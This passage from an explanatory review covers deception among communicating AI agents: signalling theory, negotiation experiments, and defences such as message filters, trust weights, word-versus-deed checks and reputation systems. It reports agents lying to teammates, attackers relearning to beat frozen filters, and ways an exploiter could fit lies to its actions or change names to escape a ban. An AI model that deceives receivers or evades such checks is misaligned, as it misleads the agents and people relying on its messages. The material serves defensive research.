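with ε greater than zero. The term with B′ cancels the sender's wish for more than ẑ, and the squared term turns any departure from ẑ into a loss. D is what signalling itself adds to an honest sender's fitness, and neither condition restricts it. If D is negative, honest signals are costly, and if it is zero, they are free. If it is positive, signalling benefits the sender whatever the receiver does. When the effects multiply, as survival and reproduction do, D also appears in the other terms, but free and even beneficial honest signals remain possible.

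Section 2's biased adviser makes this concrete. Suppose the receiver takes each report literally, and the adviser loses 2b for every unit by which its report exceeds the truth. An adviser that exaggerates by x then earns

−(x − b)² − 2bx = −x² − b²

which is highest when x is zero. Understating the state brings no charge, but it moves the act further from what the adviser wants. With a bias of 0.1, the charge is 0.2 per unit of exaggeration, or 2 per unit if an auditor checks one report in ten. An honest adviser pays nothing and the receiver learns the exact state, whereas cheap talk at that bias could distinguish only two intervals.

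The theory also fits some awkward findings about animals. Számadó and colleagues cite research in which peacocks' trains did not hinder movement, and males with longer trains took off faster than males with shorter ones. But the equations describe only what happens near an honest equilibrium, and don't show that a population will reach one. They even allow "honest" equilibria in which signal strength rises and then falls with quality, so a receiver cannot infer quality from signal strength.

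People got only part of the way in the Budapest experiment described in section 4. Számadó and colleagues varied how much more the strong signal cost than the weak one, and for whom:

| Extra cost of the strong signal | Honest signals | Decisions that followed the signal | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| The same for both types of sender | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Larger for low-quality senders | 71% | 66% | 58% |

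Honesty stayed between 57% and 60%, with no significant difference, whether the strong signal's cost to high-quality senders was positive, zero or negative.

The last column is less encouraging, because removing the motive to lie did not by itself lead receivers to use the signals. With a larger extra cost for low-quality senders, a receiver who always rewarded the strong signal and never the weak one would have been right 71% of the time. Actual receivers were right 58% of the time, mainly because they still rewarded more than a third of weak signals. Each game lasted 20 rounds with changing partners, so the convention may still have been forming.

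### Binding offers

Some messages need no checking because the channel makes them binding. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) compared this kind of channel with cheap talk. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knew what the items were worth to the other. They took turns making proposals for four to ten rounds, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of rounds, both got nothing. On the binding channel, each agent saw the other's proposal, which took effect if accepted. On the cheap-talk channel, the agents exchanged strings of arbitrary symbols while their proposals stayed hidden.

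Self-interested agents earned 87% of the highest possible joint reward with both channels open, 75% with symbols alone and 77% with no communication. With proposals alone, the middle half of the results lay between 81% and 95%. The symbols did not help these agents, who never formed a convention that lies could corrupt. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and a classifier predicted their private values from the messages barely better than chance.

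Agents that shared a reward reached 99% of the maximum with symbols, compared with 95% without communication. One agent reported its values, and the other used them to work out the division. The classifier recovered those values 81% of the time. Cao and colleagues conclude that language needs cooperation to emerge, but that is too strong, since the agents in section 2's circle game learned to communicate when their interests partly overlapped. They also suggest a narrower explanation, that their agents had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a partner whose proposals didn't match its words.

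Binding offers work for promises about what the sender will do, but they do not reveal what it knows. The self-interested agents opened with inflated demands, and their final rewards were 0.24 and 0.18 below the value of their first proposals, on a scale where 1 is the highest reward an agent could get. Similarly, a scout cannot make a binding promise that a site contains ore, because it does not control whether the ore is there.

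A scout can make a binding promise to compensate the hauler for a wasted trip. In the modified ore game, a trusted scout gains 0.4 by lying, so a guarantee of at least 0.4 makes full honesty stable, and the hauler checks the signal by making the trip. A smaller guarantee can increase lying. If the scout pays the hauler 0.3, the hauler's loss from a wasted trip falls from 4 to 3.7 times its gain from a good one. The hauler then tolerates less reliable signals, and the lie rate rises from 25% to 27%. Destroying the payment or giving it to someone else would prevent this increase.

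### Defences that receivers learn

When nobody can fine or bind the sender, receivers have to protect themselves. One way is to retrain the whole team against an exploiter, which worked in section 6. Other methods are meant to filter messages without retraining the team.

Xue and colleagues trained a filter in which a detector estimates which messages are malicious and a reconstructor replaces them with estimates of the originals. In a task where three predators had to coordinate to catch prey, a learned attacker cut the team's return by 40% in one version and 33% in another, and the filter restored it to near its original level. In a simulated traffic junction, the success rate on the easier map fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and recovered to 96.4% with the filter. The filter also restored coordination in StarCraft II battles, including some with two attackers.

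The researchers then froze the filter and let the attacker learn again. The return in the predator task fell by about 30% and 20%. Training the filter against a population of attackers made it modestly more robust, with expected returns about 2% to 11% higher than with a filter trained against one attacker. All of these attackers were trained to make the team fail, and nobody tested the filter against a self-interested sender.

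Reconstruction has a deeper limit, which Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, point out. A message is useful because it contains something the receiver doesn't know, so the receiver often has nothing from which to rebuild it. Their alternative keeps every message but gives doubtful ones less influence. Each message m adds to the receiver's preferences among its possible actions:

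preferences = base + Σ w(m) f(o, m)

Here the base comes from the receiver's own observations and memory, and f(o, m) is what message m recommends given the current observation o. The weight w(m) ranges from 0 for a message the receiver completely distrusts to 1 for one it trusts. A robot that has already searched a spot and found nothing can give little weight to a message that its target is there.

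Yu and colleagues tested this in three tasks, each with five agents that searched for food, prey or treasure. They used four kinds of attack that had not appeared in training, and their method performed best overall. A rival method that acted on the consensus of incoming messages did badly even without an attack, because it discarded true information that only one agent had. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is less robust when messages are likely to carry unique information. The attacks were altered messages rather than messages from a sender with its own goals, so the tests don't show how an exploiter would adapt.

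#### What independent evidence does to lying

The modified ore game shows how senders might respond to such a defence. Suppose the hauler has its own sensor, which is right 70% of the time. In the new equilibrium, the hauler always travels when the sensor agrees with m₀ and travels 43% of the time when it disagrees. It now responds to 83% of true signals and 60% of false ones. m₀ has to be 90% reliable for the hauler to travel when its sensor disagrees, so the lie rate falls from 25% to 11%.

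Whether the sensor reduces lying depends on what signals cost. The scout's cost of sending m₀ is 0.6 in this example. If it were 0.2, liars could break even on the sensor's mistakes alone. The hauler would never travel against its sensor, and m₀ would need to be only 63% reliable to make travelling worthwhile when the sensor agreed with it. The lie rate would rise to 58%. Giving receivers other evidence makes them harder to fool, but it can also make low-cost signals less honest.

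#### Comparing words with deeds

Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, let receivers judge messages by what their senders do. They used the coverage task from Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, including its self-interested agent. Each agent broadcasts what it claims to see. A receiver works out what it would do if it saw the same thing, then compares the value of that action with that of the sender's actual action. The receiver's trust in the sender grows during an episode when the difference is small and falls when it is large.

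Before the team re-adapted, comparing messages with actions worked about as well as a filter trained to recognise normal messages. Afterwards the team's messages had changed, so the filter started rejecting honest ones, while the comparison worked as well as before. It is also the only one of these defences tested against a sender pursuing its own reward, although that sender had not learned against the defence. An exploiter could try to choose lies that fit its own movements, and the hauler can't check a scout that only broadcasts, because there are no actions to compare with its messages. The method also requires every honest agent to evaluate actions in the same way.

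Piazza and Behzadan report that their defence distrusted honest teammates more often than it trusted the exploiter. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. For the hauler in the modified ore game, one false signal does as much harm as four true ones do good, so some excess suspicion is justified. If missing ore did more harm than acting on a false signal, the same defence could leave the hauler worse off than believing everyone.

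#### More recent methods

Work since 2025 has extended these defences without closing the main gap. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* addresses the fact that learned communication is often spread unevenly across channels. In one system, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the traffic. An adversary learns to block the most important channels, and the team retrains until it can manage without them. This improved robustness to learned attacks by 48% to 99% over rival methods, across four tasks and two communication systems. However, the training prepares agents for missing messages, which are easier to notice than plausible false ones.

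*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has agents relay what their neighbours tell them, so a receiver gets the same information by several routes and can compare the copies. The method applies to the numerical settings that agents exchange while learning. If each agent filters messages alone, different agents keep different messages, and false ones within the accepted range still bias the result. Comparing relayed copies exposes tampering along the way, but it does not expose a sender that tells everyone the same lie, because the copies agree.

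Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, looks for faulty or hostile agents among learned traffic-signal controllers, using their behaviour and the weight other agents give their messages. The AUROC was 84.3% for one attack on a grid of 25 agents and 98.2% for two attacks on a grid of 100. Murimi stresses that detection is separate from mitigation, since finding a bad agent does not show that the team performs better afterwards.

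In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) use a language model's attention, meaning how strongly it draws on different parts of its input, to score each message on six aspects of trustworthiness. These scores accumulate into a rating for each sender. The method made groups of agents significantly more robust to malicious messages. Self-interested senders that are usually truthful would be a harder test, because their honest messages would give them high ratings that make their lies effective.

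### Reputation

Ratings can change the sender's incentives as well as the receiver's decisions if the sender expects to need its reputation again. In the modified ore game, a trusted honest scout earns 0.7 per round on average, while a lie gains it 0.4. If haulers ignored a scout for one round after catching it in a lie, the scout would lose more than it had gained. For this to deter lying, news of the lie would need at least a 57% chance of reaching the next hauler, and the scout must not be able to return under a new name.

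Harsher punishment is not necessarily better. Suppose haulers permanently ignore a scout after one false signal, and sensor errors make 1% of an honest scout's signals false. After 69 signals each, half of all honest scouts will be ignored, even though their signals are 99% reliable.

A reputation also has to be based on something more reliable than the sender's own reports. *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (Hartvigsen, 2026) simulated players on a 40 × 40 grid who used tit-for-tat, copying the last move that each neighbour reported making. Each player's probability of reporting truthfully could evolve. Populations that mixed cooperators and defectors became truthful cooperators when the initial probability of telling the truth was 75% or more, but lying defectors took over when it was below 70%.

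Self-reported reputation therefore amplified existing honesty and would do little to restore a convention that had broken down. The problem would not have been apparent from the scores either, since lying defectors averaged 20 points and truthful cooperators 24. It is unclear how secure the honest outcome is, because one of Hartvigsen's calculations implies that a single lying defector can invade a population of truthful cooperators, but elsewhere the paper reports that such invasions failed.

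Identification can even help exploiters. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues had one agent negotiate with a community of ten, then measured how well it did against the cooperative members. When offers were binding and only one of the ten was cooperative, name tags raised a self-interested first mover's reward from 81% to 96% of the maximum. Name tags had a mixed effect for cooperative agents. The overall lie rate of the language-model agents in section 7 barely changed even when neighbours could see an accurate record of how often the agents had kept their word.

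### Who investigates

Somebody has to do the checking that fines and reputations depend on. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, asked whether investigators can survive in a population where everyone copies whatever pays best. Their 100 agents play a game in which members of small groups can contribute to a common pool that triples in value, and everyone in the group shares the result. Defectors openly contribute nothing. Deceivers also contribute nothing but appear to cooperate, so ordinary punishment misses them. These are the average shares of each strategy over 1,000 simulations with weaker copying:

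| Strategy | No deceivers | Deceivers but no investigators | Deceivers and separate investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes, does not punish | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| Punishes defectors individually | 99.8% | 13% | Not available |
| Punishes defectors through a common fund | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| Investigates deceivers | – | – | 3% |
| Defects openly | 0.1% | 32% | 38% |
| Deceives | – | 30% | 22% |
| Stays out of the game | 0.1% | 19% | 22% |

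In work by Sarkadi and colleagues, punishment kept almost everyone cooperating until deception became possible. The version with investigators had fewer deceivers but more open defectors, and most participants still contributed nothing. That version also removed individual punishers, so the investigators were not the only change.

The payoff formulas may explain why so few agents chose to investigate. With 75 cooperators, 20 deceivers and 5 investigators, each investigator spends an average of 2.1 per game, more than twice what a cooperator contributes. Of that, 1.5 is spent checking agents who turn out to be honest. Each investigator receives only 0.3 from the tax that supports investigators. They would spend less if they checked a random sample, but the model requires them to question everyone.

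Sarkadi and colleagues found that cooperation returned when institutions dealt with both defection and deception in a decentralised way, with the same agents investigating deceivers and punishing defectors case by case. These agents carry the burden of both jobs, so a lighter burden of checking cannot explain their success. A more likely reason is that neither kind of free-rider escapes. The model has no messages that a receiver can believe or ignore, so it bears on who should investigate deception but not on how informative signals become.

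### When receivers have stopped listening

Most of these remedies assume that someone still responds to the signals. If parents have stopped feeding children that beg, begging leaves needy children worse off, and penalizing lies gives parents no reason to start feeding them again.

Requiring a minimum response rate can restart the exchange. A needy child gains by begging once parents respond to more than about 9% of signals, while a healthy child gains only above 60%. If a designer requires parents to respond to 20% of begging, needy children will gain by begging and healthy ones will lose. Begging then becomes a reliable sign of need, and because each response gains the parent 0.06, parents have a reason to respond more often than the rule requires. Once they respond to more than 60%, healthy children gain by begging again, so an expected fine for lying of at least 0.042 should be in place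 by then.

This works only if senders still experiment enough to discover that someone is responding. It is also risky if parents stopped responding because every child was begging, since they would lose 0.09 on average from each response until the healthy children stopped begging. If the receiver cannot tolerate even one serious mistake, the designer should restart the convention in simulation or on low-stakes tasks.

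### Choosing a remedy

Which measure to use depends mainly on who controls the sender and who can find out the truth. Measures aimed at incentives will not help if the false messages come from faulty sensors, so the tests in section 8 should come first.

| Situation | Remedy to try | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The designer sets the sender's rewards | Give the sender a large enough stake in the receiver's losses | The exploiter comes from outside, or the receiver's own stake rises too |
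| Someone can learn the true state afterwards | Random checks with fines for false messages | The expected fine is less than a successful lie gains, or checking stops once lies become rare |
| The message concerns the sender's own future act | Binding offers | The message is a claim about the world |
| Receivers have evidence of their own | Weigh each message against that evidence | Only the sender knows the fact, or signals are so cheap that lying increases |
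| Receivers can watch what senders do | Compare words with deeds | The exploiter's acts fit its lies, or honest agents behave unusually |
| Others could alter messages on the way | Send copies by several routes | The original sender is the one lying |
| Senders keep their identities and meet receivers again | Records kept by receivers, with short exclusions | Senders change names or report on themselves, or one honest mistake brings a permanent ban |
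| No central authority can check messages | Share investigation and punishment among the agents | A few agents bear most of the cost |
| Receivers already ignore the signal | A minimum response rate, followed by fines | Senders no longer try the signal, or a single mistake is too damaging |

Combining remedies can help, because a fine needs receivers who still respond to messages, and a minimum response rate needs another measure to restrain liars later. Before relying on any of these remedies, the developer should train a self-interested sender against the finished defence while the receivers keep learning. The developer should measure both how often senders lie and how often receivers act on true messages, because a defence that makes receivers ignore everyone also stops exploiters from gaining anything.
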